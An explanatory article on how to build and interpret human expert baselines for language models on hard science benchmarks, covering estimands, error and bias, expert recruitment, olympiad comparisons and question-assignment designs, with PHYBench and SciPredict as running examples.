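# Setting a human expert baseline for language models on hard science problems

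## What a human baseline measures

A human baseline is the score of a defined group of people on a benchmark, which is a fixed set of questions with a reference answer for each. Researchers use the baseline as a reference point for language models. To compare models, a tester gives them all the same questions, marks each answer against the reference, and reports each model's accuracy, which is the share of its answers that are correct. People can take the same test, and those who do so for the baseline are called participants.

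A single question on a hard science benchmark can take a specialist half an hour. Qiu, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *PHYBench*, published 500 physics problems that students at Peking University had written and checked. In one of them, reprinted in *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026), three identical balls lie touching on a smooth surface, a rope runs around them at the height of their centres, and a fourth ball rests on top. The solver has to find the tension in the rope in terms of P, the weight of one ball. The reference answer is √6P/18, or about 0.14P. Only the final expression counts toward accuracy, so a solution that is correct until a slip in the last line is marked wrong.

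### What a model's score leaves open

A model's score of 40% on a benchmark could mean that the questions are too hard for most specialists, that people find them easy but models don't, or that many of the reference answers are wrong.

Many researchers also remove questions that current models can already solve, which makes comparisons between humans and models harder to interpret. For OpenAI's *FrontierScience*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026) had former olympiad medallists and national team coaches write olympiad-style science problems. They tested the problems on the company's internal models and sent back any that a model solved to be changed. GPT-5.2 later scored 77% on the finished set. Wang and colleagues ran no human baseline, so it is unclear whether a medallist would score higher or much lower.

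A similar filter can produce a test that people find easy. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, looked for simple tasks, such as counting mugs in a picture. They kept a task only if at least one model from a small panel failed it at least once in four tries. They gave 315 of these questions to people with pen and paper, four people to a question. The people got 80.3% of the answers right, and the median question took them a minute and a half. A reader could not have learned from the model failures alone that these questions were easy for people and the FrontierScience ones presumably hard.

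A human baseline lets readers compare a model's score with human performance. PhD-level experts wrote GPQA, a multiple-choice science test. Wang and colleagues report that GPT-4 scored 39% on it in November 2023, when the expert baseline was 70%. GPT-5.2 scored 92% two years later. The 70% baseline shows that models overtook the experts between those dates. An audit in *HumanVQA* (2026) found that 52 of 101 reports on benchmarks for models that handle images and text gave no human baseline.

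### One set of answers, many human scores

"Human performance" could mean any of several quantities, so researchers who test people must still choose which one to report. Statisticians call the exact quantity that a study sets out to estimate the estimand. An invented example shows how much these quantities can differ. Five physicists answer the same ten questions, with each answer scored 1 if correct and 0 if wrong.

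| Participant | Q1 | Q2 | Q3 | Q4 | Q5 | Q6 | Q7 | Q8 | Q9 | Q10 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 90% |
| B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 50% |
| C | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 30% |
| D | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 30% |
| E | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 20% |

These fifty marks yield at least six human scores:

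| Estimand | How to compute it here | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Average expert (mean) | Add the five scores and divide by five | 44% |
| Median expert | Rank the five people and take the middle one | 30% |
| Upper quartile | Take the score three quarters of the way up the ranking, here B's | 50% |
| Best individual | Take the highest score | 90% |
| Panel, majority vote | Count a question as solved if at least three people got it right | 30% |
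| Panel, any member | Count a question as solved if at least one person got it right | 100% |

A model that scores 60% on these questions beats the average physicist, the median physicist and the majority vote, but it loses to A and, by a wide margin, to the pooled panel. The same result could truthfully be reported as "model surpasses experts" or "experts still ahead".

Epoch AI's *How well do humans perform on FrontierMath?* describes a contest at MIT in which about forty strong undergraduates and specialists, in eight teams, worked on 23 questions from the FrontierMath mathematics benchmark. The average team solved 19% of the questions, and the teams combined solved 35%, counting every question that at least one team solved. The model o4-mini-medium scored 22%, which is above the team average but below the combined score. Epoch AI concluded that the definition of "human baseline" is somewhat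 ambiguous.

Older language benchmarks mixed different measures of human performance with less disclosure. Declerck, Tedeschi and colleagues (2023), in *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?*, traced the human scores on SuperGLUE, a collection of ten language tasks. The human score of 80% on a word-meaning task was an average of individual scores, while the 93.6% on a task about whether one sentence follows from another came from a majority vote among five people. The leaderboard showed both in the same row. *Recent Advances in Natural Language Inference* (2019) also lists the practice of testing researchers who helped make the dataset and calling the result an expert ceiling. Voting tends to raise a score when most people get most questions right. It can lower the score on very hard questions, as in the invented example, where the vote discards nearly all the correct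 answers to questions that only A could solve.

The "any member" score depends on how many people the researchers ask. If each person solves a question with probability p, independently of the others, then the chance that at least one of k people solves it is 1 − (1 − p)^k. For p = 0.2, this is 20% with one person, 67% with five and 89% with ten. Real people tend to fail the same questions, so the actual score rises more slowly. In *H-ARC* (2024), a study of grid puzzles, about ten people tried each puzzle, and 98.8% of the puzzles were solved by at least one person. *H-ARC* notes that more people would probably have raised the figure.

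*ARC-AGI-2* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2025), which introduces a later set of such puzzles, reports three human figures. People succeeded on 66% of all attempts and on 75% when the results are grouped by task, and 100% of the tasks were solved by at least two people. The 100% figure largely restates the entry rule, because a puzzle entered the final set only after at least two people had solved some part of it. It does establish that people can solve the puzzles, which is what the builders wanted to know, but it doesn't estimate how a typical person would do.

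The best individual is also an awkward reference, because the top score in a group tends to rise as the group grows. In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) prefer to place a model at a percentile of the human sample, such as the median or the 99th percentile, and note that the uncertainty around a maximum is hard to quantify. Still, chess programs have long been compared with champions, and olympiads make the same kind of comparison easy. *P1-VL* (2026) reports that on the theory exam of the 2025 International Physics Olympiad, the gold-medal threshold was 19.7 points out of 30, the best human scored 29.2, and Gemini 3 Pro scored 25.2. In *ScienceArena* (2026), its successor, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 29.45 on the same exam, slightly above the best human. On the 2025 chemistry olympiad, it passed the gold threshold but scored about eight points below the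 winner, out of 60.

The choice of human baseline should depend on the claim being tested. Testing whether a model does better than a typical specialist requires the experts' mean or median score. A pooled panel is the right reference for whether people can solve the problems at all.

### Whose score, on which questions

An estimand also needs a set of questions and a target population, the group that the participants should represent. Burnell and colleagues, who want to compare models with people in general, propose adults with at least an upper secondary education. For a hard physics test, the target might be all national olympiad medallists or all physics doctoral students, and these groups could score quite differently. The choice matters even on an ordinary language task. In *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026), people judged whether "they" referred to one person or several. Paid online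 workers got about 69% right, whether or not they declared expertise in English, while local students got 80.8%.

The score also depends on the questions. After their first round of testing, Kelly and colleagues dropped every question that fewer than three of the four people who tried it had solved, and then removed more in a quality check. Human accuracy rose from 80.3% on the original 315 questions to 90.8% on the 136 that remained, with no change in anyone's ability. A human score on one benchmark therefore can't serve as the baseline for another. In *PhysElite*, Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026) tested 15 prize-winning secondary-school students on a newer olympiad-level physics benchmark. The students scored 48.5%, against 33.7% for the best model tested.

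A complete estimand is therefore something like "the mean accuracy of all olympiad medallists over all 500 questions". Researchers record the data for estimating it in a coverage table, with a row for each participant and a column for each question. Each cell shows whether and how the participant answered that question. The grid of five physicists above is a coverage table with every cell full. Filling every cell takes a long time when the problems are hard. At half an hour each, 500 questions would take one participant 250 hours, so real tables are mostly empty, and researchers have to estimate the missing results.

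### Chance error and bias

A baseline measured on a sample depends partly on chance, because the score would have been slightly different if other medallists had taken part or the same ones had been given other questions. The standard error is the typical size of this chance error. If n answers are independent and each has the same probability p of being right, it equals √(p(1 − p)/n). With 60 correct answers out of 100, that is √(0.6 × 0.4/100) = 0.049, or about 5 percentage points. Because n is under the square root, halving the standard error takes four times as many answers, so 400 answers at the same accuracy would reduce it to about 2.4 points.

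A confidence interval is a range calculated from the standard error so that it would contain the true value in a stated share of repeated studies, usually 95%. For an average over many answers, the 95% interval extends about two standard errors to either side, so 60 correct out of 100 gives an interval from about 50% to 70%. The 95% describes the method over many repetitions, and nobody can tell from a single interval whether it contains the true value. The symbol "±" sometimes means one standard error and sometimes the half-width of a 95% interval, which is about twice as large.

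Bias is error that tends in the same direction each time a study is repeated. For example, medallists might have a mean accuracy of 50% overall, while those in regular practice average 60%. If only those in regular practice volunteer, a study with 100 answers would typically report an interval of roughly 50% to 70%, which just about includes the true mean for all medallists. With 10,000 answers, the interval would shrink to roughly 59% to 61%. The extra data make the estimate more precise for the wrong group, and readers are worse off because the narrower interval inspires more trust.

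Volunteering is only one source of bias. If participants have seen some of the questions before, the human score will be too high. Xu and colleagues collected their problems from the training materials of 15 first-prize-winning students at local secondary schools, then recruited 15 students who fit the same description for the baseline. If these are the same people, some of them had probably practised on the test. Faulty marking can push a score down, and Ansari and colleagues later found that PHYBench's automatic marker had rejected many correct answers from models. A standard error measures only random variation, so researchers have to look for each of these biases separately.

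### The PHYBench baseline

PHYBench makes a good running example because its human baseline is larger than most and its design is fairly typical. The problems range from high-school exercises to olympiad difficulty, and every answer is a single symbolic expression, like the rope tension above. Qiu and colleagues recruited 81 students from Peking University's School of Physics, 50 of them gold medallists in the Chinese Physics Olympiad. Each student received eight problems and, according to the project page, had three hours.

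This produced 559 valid answer sheets for problems in the public dataset. Each sheet must hold one answer to one problem, since 81 students with eight problems each make 648 assignments. The count leaves out the other 89 assignments. Coverage is thin. If every student had answered all 500 questions, there would be 40,500 answers, and 559 is 1.4% of that. On average, this is about seven answers per student and just over one per question.

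Qiu and colleagues scored the answers on accuracy, which gives no partial credit, and on their Expression Edit Distance (EED) score. The EED score runs from 0 to 100 and gives partial credit to a wrong expression that is a few small edits away from the reference answer.

| Measure | Students, average | Students, upper quartile | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 61.9 ± 2.1% | 71.4% | 36.9% |
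| EED score | 70.4 ± 1.8 | 80.4 | 49.5 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best model at the time, trailed the average student by 25 points of accuracy. Qiu and colleagues concluded, at the 99% confidence level, that the experts outperformed every model they tested. They estimated the uncertainties with 10,000 rounds of the bootstrap, which resamples the data at random with replacement and recomputes the score each time. Which variation the ± 2.1 covers depends on what they resampled.

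Qiu and colleagues write in the paper that the upper quartile of the human scores reached 71.4%, and on the project page that the "top quartile" did. This could mean either the cut-off above which the best quarter of students begins or the average within that quarter, which would normally be higher. The figure looks like one student's score at the cut-off, since five correct answers out of seven make 71.4% and there were about seven valid answers per student, but this evidence is only suggestive.

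The 81 students also commented on whether each question was clear and had a unique solution, and Qiu and colleagues used these comments to cut a pool of 757 questions to the final 500. Removing faulty questions improves the test, but students are also likely to get confusing questions wrong, so it is hard to say how much of the 61.9% comes from removing such questions.

The baseline is a result of April 2025, set against the models of that month, and the later sections test what it supports.

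## Choosing and recruiting the experts

PHYBench's human baseline of 61.9% comes from 81 students at one physics school, so it applies to other people only if they resemble those students. Recruitment therefore largely determines whom a baseline applies to.

### From a claim to an entry rule

Researchers should choose experts based on the claim they want to make. They need olympiad medallists to show that a model solves physics problems better than medallists do, and people who do research in chemistry to show that it could stand in for a research chemist. "Experts" is too vague to define the target population, because nobody could list them all or check whether a given person qualifies. Definitions that would work include "everyone who won gold in the Chinese Physics Olympiad between 2020 and 2024" and "people with a doctorate in organic chemistry who have published in the field in the past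 three years".

Ideally, a stranger could check from documents whether someone meets the criterion for being an expert. Medals and degrees are easy to check, but they may be many years old. A publication record shows recent activity, but it is hard to tell from a paper with forty authors what any one of them can do. Researchers can also set a qualifying test, which measures the skill itself but is partly circular. If only people who score 70% on similar problems may take part, a high baseline is largely a result of that rule. Self-description is the easiest criterion to apply and probably the worst. In the pronoun study mentioned earlier, online workers who declared expertise in English did no better than those who didn't.

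### Finding and inviting people

Researchers can recruit experts from a list of eligible people, such as published contest results, or through a channel, such as a department's mailing list or a company that supplies specialists. With a list, they can invite a random sample and count the refusals. A channel is faster and often the only realistic way to reach busy specialists. But with a channel, researchers don't know how many people saw the invitation and ignored it, and members of one department share teachers, courses and an entrance exam.

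Refusals bias the baseline more when they are common and when the people who refuse differ from those who accept. Suppose a share r of those invited take part and average a, while the rest would have averaged b. The mean for everyone invited would be ra + (1 − r)b, so the participants' mean is too high by (1 − r)(a − b). If 20% accept and average 60%, and the others would have averaged 50%, the baseline is 8 points too high. At 60% acceptance, the same averages give an error of 4 points. Researchers never observe b, but if they recruit from a list, they can compare the medal colours and years of those who accepted and those who declined to get some idea of how much the groups differ.

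The wording of the invitation also affects who signs up. "Can you beat the AI?" will probably attract confident, well-practiced people. A plain statement of the hours, pay and type of problem is less enticing but also less likely to skew the sample.

### Screening, matching and pay

Before the test, researchers should confirm each person's credential, ask whether they have written, reviewed or seen any of the questions, and set the grounds for exclusion. Otherwise, in the invented grid of five physicists, someone could decide after the test that E, who scored 20%, was "not really an expert". Dropping E would raise the group's mean from 44% to 50%.

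Matching experts to questions in their subfield matters more for some benchmarks than for others. Olympiads have a common syllabus, so any medallist can reasonably attempt any olympiad problem. But a laser physicist may have little advantage over any other educated person on a question about plant biology. Matching gives each question a fair human attempt, but the baseline then measures the accuracy of specialists who each stay within their own field. The model has to answer every question, and perhaps no single person could reach the specialists' combined score. Comparing the model with that score is fair if the claim is about replacing a specialist, but severe if the claim is about performing as well as a well-trained scientist in general.

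Researchers also have to choose how narrowly to match experts to questions. Matching by a broad field such as physics is easy, but it may send a question on plasmas to someone who works on semiconductors. Narrow matching avoids this but leaves few eligible experts for each question.

A flat fee gives participants little reason to persist with a hard problem, while a fee per question rewards speed. A bonus for correct answers encourages effort but also makes it more tempting to look them up, so it works best under supervision. Professors may worry about an embarrassing score, so promising anonymity probably helps to recruit them.

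Few studies publish their costs. *SciPredict* (Sehwag, Lau and colleagues, 2026) reports that building a benchmark of 405 science questions took 7,380 expert hours and $336,000, or about $46 an hour. At that rate, 81 people working three hours each, as at Peking University, would cost about $11,000.

### What a medal shows

A physics olympiad medal shows that someone solved hard problems in secondary school, under a time limit and a particular syllabus. *Evaluating GPT- and Reasoning-based Large Language Models on Physics Olympiad Problems* (Tschisgale, Maus and colleagues, 2025) describes the four stages of selection in the German contest. Students do the first stage as homework over an extended period, on problems that mostly fit the school curriculum. From the second stage on, they sit written exams that follow the International Physics Olympiad syllabus and go well beyond German school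 physics. Earlier research cited in the paper found that problem-solving ability was the main predictor of success.

Physics olympiads test skills close to those PHYBench measures, so medallists are a sensible group to test on it. A medal is weaker evidence of current practice. A 25-year-old who won one at 17 may have hardly touched a mechanics problem since, or may have become much better. A medal is also weak evidence of research skill. As Tschisgale and colleagues point out, an olympiad problem contains all the information needed and usually has few routes to the answer, while problems in professional physics often lack a clear starting point or goal.

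Medallists also vary widely in ability. *HIPHO* (Yu, Wan and colleagues, 2025) lists medal thresholds for recent physics contests, based on medallists' theory exam scores. At the 2024 International Physics Olympiad, the bronze threshold was 3.6 points out of 30, the gold threshold was 20.8, and the best contestant scored 29.4. A medallist from that year could therefore have earned anything from 12% to 98% of the theory marks. The contest also has an experimental exam, which may explain how someone with so few theory marks won a medal. An entry rule should specify the contest, the medal colour and the year.

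### The PHYBench students

Qiu and colleagues call their participants "human experts" and elsewhere describe them as undergraduates. They write in one passage that 50 of the 81 had reached "gold medal-level performance" in the Chinese Physics Olympiad, and in another that the same 50 were gold medallists. A reader could check a medal against the official results, but "medal-level" might include a student who did equally well on a practice paper. The slight inconsistency is probably just loose wording. For the other 31 students, they give no qualification in the main text beyond membership of the School of Physics.

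The paper also doesn't give separate scores for medallists and the other students, so the 61.9% can't be read as the medallists' score. If every student answered the same number of problems, the overall score would be 61.9% whether medallists averaged 70% and the others 49%, or both groups averaged 61.9%.

Qiu and colleagues report that fewer than 10% of the human experts scored below 30%, which on seven problems means two or fewer correct. If every student had a 62% chance on each problem, about 8% of them would score that low by chance. With the 70% and 49% split, about 11% would. The reported figure slightly favours a smaller difference between the groups, but it is not conclusive, and these calculations are rough because they treat all problems as equally hard.

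Recruiting from a single university limits the target population more than the mixture does. Students at other universities may have had different training, and a group in which three in five reached national gold level is well above the typical physics undergraduate. The sample represents strong physics students at Peking University. That is enough to show that a capable group of people was far ahead of the models of April 2025, but not to support a claim about physicists, or about medallists in general.

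A more awkward problem is that the 178 students who wrote and refined the questions came from the same school as the baseline participants. There is no rule in the paper's main text excluding them from the baseline. Qiu and colleagues thank "more than a hundred students" in the acknowledgements for taking part in the project. If the two groups didn't overlap, they would total 259 students, so the phrase fits a partial overlap somewhat better, but this is weak evidence.

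Participants who had already seen a problem as its writer or reviewer probably raised the human baseline only slightly. If all 81 participants had also written questions and the organisers had assigned problems at random, each answer would have had a 1 in 178 chance of coming from the problem's writer, or about 3 of the 559 answers. Reviewers saw problems too. If five students had worked on each problem, about 16 answers would have come from someone who had already seen it. If these students had solved all of those problems instead of the usual 62%, overall accuracy would have risen by about one point, compared with the experts' 25-point lead over the best model.

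This estimate assumes that classmates didn't discuss the problems. It also leaves out prior exposure to the source material, which is harder to measure. Qiu and colleagues adapted the questions from existing physics exercises, some of them not public, so a student with no part in the project might have seen the original in a course or in olympiad training.

### Doctorate holders and working researchers

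For questions beyond the olympiad syllabus, researchers usually turn to people with doctorates or research posts.

| Reference group | What the credential shows | What it leaves open | Questions it suits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olympiad medallists | Fast solving of closed problems at secondary school | Current practice, research skill | Olympiad-style problems |
| Doctorate holders | Years of original work on a narrow topic | Speed, breadth, whether they still do research | Graduate-level questions in their own field |
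| Working researchers | Current activity in a field | Individual level, which varies widely with seniority | Predicting results, judging methods |

SciPredict is a good test of the last two groups. Each question describes a real experiment and requires a prediction of its outcome, such as how three copper catalysts compare in breaking down hydrogen peroxide at 0 °C and at 36 °C. All the experiments come from studies published after March 2025, so their results are less likely to be in a model's training data.

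Sehwag and colleagues recruited the baseline participants separately from the question writers, which avoids the doubt about PHYBench. The participants were also better qualified than the writers, as 74.4% of them held a doctorate, compared with 54.5% of the writers. Another 17.9% of the participants held a master's degree and 7.7% a bachelor's degree. By main field, 48.7% of the participants were biologists, 33.3% chemists and 17.9% physicists.

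Sehwag and colleagues give these percentages without the number of people. The smallest group that fits them and the published shares by country is 39, which would mean 29 people with doctorates, and 19 biologists, 13 chemists and 7 physicists. A multiple such as 78 would also fit. The scores match exactly one answer per question, with 82 correct out of 405, so 39 people would have answered about ten questions each.

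| Accuracy (%) | Biology | Chemistry | Physics | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 23.2 | 8.8 | 26.0 | 20.2 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 24.5 | 26.1 | 26.0 | 25.3 |
| GPT-5.2 | 20.7 | 19.0 | 22.0 | 20.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 16.4 | 13.4 | 12.3 | 14.7 |

Six of the 15 models scored above the experts. Scale AI, which built the benchmark, lists the same model scores on its *SciPredict* leaderboard, with Gemini 3 Pro at the top and Llama 3.1 8B at the bottom. When the experts answered the questions again with a list of relevant background facts, their score rose only from 20.2% to 21.0%. Gemini 3 Pro's score rose to 27.3% with the same help.

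The experts did have one clear advantage in knowing which questions they could answer. Their accuracy was about 80% on outcomes they rated as very predictable without running the experiment, and about 5% on those they rated as impossible to predict. The models' accuracy stayed near 20% however predictable they rated the outcome. A baseline that recorded only accuracy would not have shown this difference.

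The matching of experts to questions looks less secure. Sehwag and colleagues write that evaluators answered questions within their area of active research, but their published list of participants' specialisms by subfield includes zoology under quantum physics, particle physics and laser physics, and "Digital technologies applied to education" under organic chemistry. These entries don't fit the claim of close matching, though some may be clerical errors or belong to people with more than one specialism.

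The chemistry score adds to the doubt. The experts got 9 of 102 chemistry questions right (about 9%), fewer than any of the 15 models, which averaged about 18%. Around 40% of the benchmark's questions are multiple choice with three or four options. If the chemistry questions have the same mix and one right option each, someone who guessed at random on the multiple-choice questions and got all the others wrong would score 10% to 13%. The questions may have misled chemists, the wrong people may have answered them, or some participants may not have tried very hard. A few easy control questions in each field would have helped tell these explanations apart.

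Participants also seem to have been free to consult the literature, while the models worked without web search. In one published response, a physicist supports a numerical answer by citing particular figures in two earlier papers.

BrainBench, a neuroscience benchmark that also tests predictions of study results, has a larger baseline of working researchers. The Decoder's *LLMs can outperform neuroscientists at predicting research outcomes* reports that 171 neuroscientists took part. They had worked in the field for 10.1 years on average, and some were still graduate students while others were professors. Every participant judged nine cases, for a total of about 1,540 judgements. They were right 63.4% of the time, compared with 81.4% for the models. *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results* (2024), the paper that introduced the benchmark, also found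 that the models' answers were more often correct when their confidence was high, unlike in SciPredict. Because the participants' seniority varied so widely, their average score is hard to apply to any one kind of researcher, and separate scores for students and professors would be more useful.

### Contest results as a ready-made baseline

Researchers can avoid recruitment by giving models an exam that people have already taken. Yu and colleagues did this with 360 problems from 13 theory exams, set by seven physics contests in 2024 and 2025. They marked the models' answers for partial credit, following the official marking schemes where these existed, and gave a model a medal if its score reached the threshold for human contestants. They left out contests that had published no human scores, including the Chinese Physics Olympiad, in which 50 of the PHYBench students had excelled.

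In 2025, the best models won 12 golds and a silver. *P1-VL* reports that by February 2026, Gemini 3 Pro had gold on all 13 papers and GPT-5.2 had 12 golds and a silver. Gemini 3 Pro also beat the best human on 4 of the 13 papers. Scores for six of the papers show how much the human reference varies.

| Exam | Full marks | Marks open to models | Gold threshold | Best human | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
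| International 2024 | 30 | 29.3 | 20.8 | 29.4 | 25.2 |
| Asian 2025 | 30 | 30.0 | 23.3 | 30.0 | 28.3 |
| European 2025 | 30 | 29.0 | 16.5 | 27.0 | 21.0 |
| Nordic-Baltic 2025 | 72 | 43.5 | 28.6 | 53.2 | 37.1 |
| Pan Pearl River Delta 2024 | 100 | 98.0 | 52.0 | 66.5 | 76.2 |
| Pan Pearl River Delta Mechanics 2024 | 100 | 100.0 | 51.0 | 51.0 | 74.8 |

Science olympiad contestants make an attractive baseline. The International Physics Olympiad alone brings together several hundred students a year, many more than a benchmark team could recruit. They have trained for months or years and care a great deal about the result, so low effort is unlikely to be a problem. Independent examiners mark their work, and the medal thresholds are public.

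A medal threshold depends on the contest and who entered it. Yu and colleagues class the Pan Pearl River Delta mechanics papers as easy and the international olympiad papers as hard. Yet the best contestant on the 2024 mechanics paper got only 51% of the marks, while the best at that year's international olympiad got 98%. This is probably because the international contest draws far stronger students, although time pressure may also play a part. A model can therefore beat every human on the easier paper but lose to the winner of the harder one, and counting its gold medals treats these results as equal.

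Entrants also select themselves, and for the international exams their countries select them again. Their results describe keen, trained teenagers and can't stand for physics students in general, let alone physicists. The round also matters within a single contest. Tschisgale and colleagues compared participants in the German olympiad with two OpenAI models from 2024, GPT-4o and o1-preview, and both did better than the participants on average. An average over everyone who sends in the first-round homework would be a much weaker reference than an average over finalists, so anyone claiming that a model beat "olympiad participants" needs to name the round.

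Published thresholds leave out most of the coverage table because they give only a few points on the distribution of total scores and don't show which contestant solved which problem. Researchers can use them to check whether a model would have won a medal, but not to calculate the contestants' mean accuracy or to recompute the human score after dropping a faulty question.

Models and human contestants may have taken different exams. Yu and colleagues use only the theory papers, so the comparison omits laboratory work, which is part of a physicist's training and of the real olympiad. On the 2025 Nordic-Baltic paper, models could earn at most 43.5 of the 72 marks, but the human gold threshold stayed at 28.6. A model therefore needed 66% of the marks available to it for a gold medal, compared with 40% for a person. The best human scored 53.2, more than any model could have earned.

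The most serious weakness is that the questions are public. Contestants see them for the first time in the exam room, but a later model's training data may include both the problems and the official solutions. *P1-VL* took about half of its training problems from olympiads and stopped at 2023, which kept the 2024 and 2025 papers out of that training set. Tschisgale and colleagues had some protection because many German olympiad problems never appear online. Outsiders can't check what most commercial models were trained on, so the safest comparison uses an exam held after the model's release.

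## Sharing the questions among the participants

One person would need 250 hours to answer all 500 PHYBench questions. At SciPredict's rate of about $46 an hour, that would cost $11,500, or roughly $930,000 for all 81 students. Research-level questions take longer. Wang and colleagues designed the research tasks in FrontierScience to take an expert at least three to five hours each, so 100 of them would take one person at least 300 to 500 hours. Researchers therefore give each participant a small share of the questions, and how they divide them affects both the bias and the precision of the baseline.

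### Plans for assigning questions

The simplest plan is to give every participant the same small set of questions. In *EgoIntent* (2026), a benchmark about short steps in videos, three raters all answered the same 320 of its 3,014 items, so researchers can compare the raters directly and pool their votes. But the human score depends on which items are chosen. The subset has 21 or 22 items from each of 15 scenes, which differs from the mix in the full benchmark, so the human score is comparable only with model scores on the same 320 items.

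Another option is to give each participant a different random block of questions. For *RAIL* (2026), a test of how well models understand sound, researchers drew 640 items from about 6,000 and gave each participant 100 of them in random order. Seven purely random selections would miss about 30% of the items, so the researchers required every group of seven participants to cover all 640. Each item received two to five answers.

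Educational testers use a stricter plan called a balanced incomplete block design. They divide the questions into blocks and give each person only some of the blocks, so that every block appears equally often and every pair of blocks appears together equally often. Gonzalez and Rutkowski, in *Principles of multiple matrix booklet designs and parameter recovery in large-scale assessments*, describe a version with seven blocks and seven test forms, which the US national assessment of schoolchildren (NAEP) brought into education:

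| Block | Comes first in | Comes second in | Comes third in |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Form 1 | Form 7 | Form 5 |
| B | Form 2 | Form 1 | Form 6 |
| C | Form 3 | Form 2 | Form 7 |
| D | Form 4 | Form 3 | Form 1 |
| E | Form 5 | Form 4 | Form 2 |
| F | Form 6 | Form 5 | Form 3 |
| G | Form 7 | Form 6 | Form 4 |

Form 1, for example, consists of blocks A, B and D, in that order. Across the forms, each block appears once in each position, so fatigue affects them all alike. Designs of this kind keep testing time to about an hour and a half per student, according to *Student Test Form and Booklet Block Design* from the National Center for Education Statistics, which runs NAEP.

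Having at least one person answer both questions in every possible pair isn't feasible on a hard benchmark. Five hundred questions form 124,750 pairs, and a person who answers eight questions covers 28 of them, so covering every pair would take at least 4,456 people. Researchers need the pairs to estimate how strongly success on one question correlates with success on another, but the average score is unbiased if every question gets the same number of answers from randomly assigned people. NAEP also relaxes the pairing requirement in some designs, such as the 16-booklet one in NCES's *Example of a Partially Balanced Incomplete Block (pBIB) Design*, where some blocks of questions appear together more often than others.

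Researchers can also give different groups some questions in common, called linking questions. Suppose one group averages 70% on block A and another averages 50% on block B. The first group may be stronger, or block A may be easier. If both groups do equally well on the linking questions, block A is probably easier. TIMSS, an international school test, used links of this kind in 2007. Gonzalez and Rutkowski explain that its organisers split 215 mathematics questions into 14 blocks, gave each student a booklet containing two of them, and put every block in two different booklets.

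Linking requires more answers. Giving every PHYBench question to two people, for example, would have required 1,000 answers, or about 143 students answering seven questions each. With random assignment, the groups are equally strong on average, so links are mostly a safeguard. They matter more when researchers assign questions by field, as Sehwag and colleagues did for SciPredict, because the groups may then differ in ability.

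When several people answer the same question, researchers also need a rule for combining the answers. *RAIL* averages the scores within each item and then across items, so an item with five answers counts no more than one with two. For PhysElite, Xu and colleagues had two or three students answer each problem and kept the highest score, so the published 48.5% is a best-of-two-or-three score. If students failed independently, individual accuracy would be about 28% with two students per problem, or 20% with three. Students tend to fail the same problems, so the real average is probably higher, but it could still be below the best model's 33.7%. Each student contributed about 2,000 answers, which was feasible because many were first attempts the students had recorded in their own training. Xu and colleagues state that these students were not the ones whose training materials supplied the problems,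 which removes the earlier doubt about prior practice.

### Free choice and skipped questions

Letting participants choose their own questions is convenient but biases the score. Suppose half the questions are easy, with 80% of answers correct, and half are hard, with 40% correct, so the true mean is 60%. A participant who picks six easy questions and two hard ones would average 70%. Adding participants wouldn't remove the bias, because they would all tend to pick the same way.

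School examiners have long known about this problem. Wainer and Thissen (1994), in *On Examinee Choice in Educational Testing*, reviewed exams that let candidates choose which questions to answer, and asked whether the options were equally difficult and how testers could adjust for it if they weren't. The adjustment depends on how candidates would have done on the questions they avoided, which nobody knows. It therefore rests on assumptions that can't be tested, a difficulty that Thissen, Wainer and Wang (1993) acknowledge in the title of *On the Viability of Some Untestable Assumptions in Equating Exams*.

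Participants who skip questions are also choosing which ones to answer, though to a lesser degree. *Missing Data on Physics Exams* (2026) found that the rate of blank answers differed between demographic groups and between courses. Long or difficult exams may lead some students to skip questions on purpose, but that wouldn't explain the differences between groups. In *An Audit of Measurement Quality and Answer Bias* (2026), a study of classroom polls, students answered harder items only slightly less often (a correlation of −0.24), and strong and weak students answered items of about equal difficulty. People have more reason to give up on half-hour physics problems, so the same result may not hold there.

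Both obvious ways of scoring a blank can bias the result. A simulation in *On the Treatment of Missing Item Responses in Educational Large-Scale Assessment Data* showed that counting blanks as wrong can pull the mean down, while ignoring them typically pushes it up. For PHYBench, 89 of the 648 assignments produced no valid answer to a published question, though some of these may have involved questions that the organisers later dropped. The students' accuracy would fall from 61.9% to 53.4% if all 89 were blanks and counted as wrong, and would rise to 67.1% if all 89 would have been correct. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 36.9%, well below both figures.

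### The variance of the mean

Even with perfectly random assignment, the score depends on who took part and what they answered. A participant's mark on a question can be written as the overall mean plus three departures from it. One belongs to the person, who may be stronger or weaker than average, and another to the question, which may be easier or harder. The third, called the residual, covers everything else, such as an algebra slip or a topic that this person happened to know well. The variance of an average of independent departures is the variance of one departure divided by their number. With even workloads, this gives

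variance of the mean = V_people / P + V_questions / Q + V_residual / N

where P is the number of people, Q the number of different questions and N the number of answers. The standard error is the square root of the total. Judd, Westfall and Kenny (2017), in *Experiments with More Than One Random Factor*, use a fuller version of this breakdown to plan psychology experiments in which a sample of people responds to a sample of words, faces or other items.

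At 61.9% accuracy, a single answer marked 0 or 1 has a variance of 0.619 × 0.381 = 0.236. Suppose, for illustration, that 10% of this comes from differences between people, 30% from differences between questions, and 60% is residual. People's true accuracies would then typically differ from the average by about 15 percentage points, and questions by about 27. With 81 people, 500 questions and 560 answers, the variance of the measured accuracy is 0.0236/81 + 0.0708/500 + 0.1415/560 = 0.00069, so the standard error is 2.6 points. If 10 people give the 560 answers instead, the first term rises to 0.00236 and the standard error to 5.2 points.

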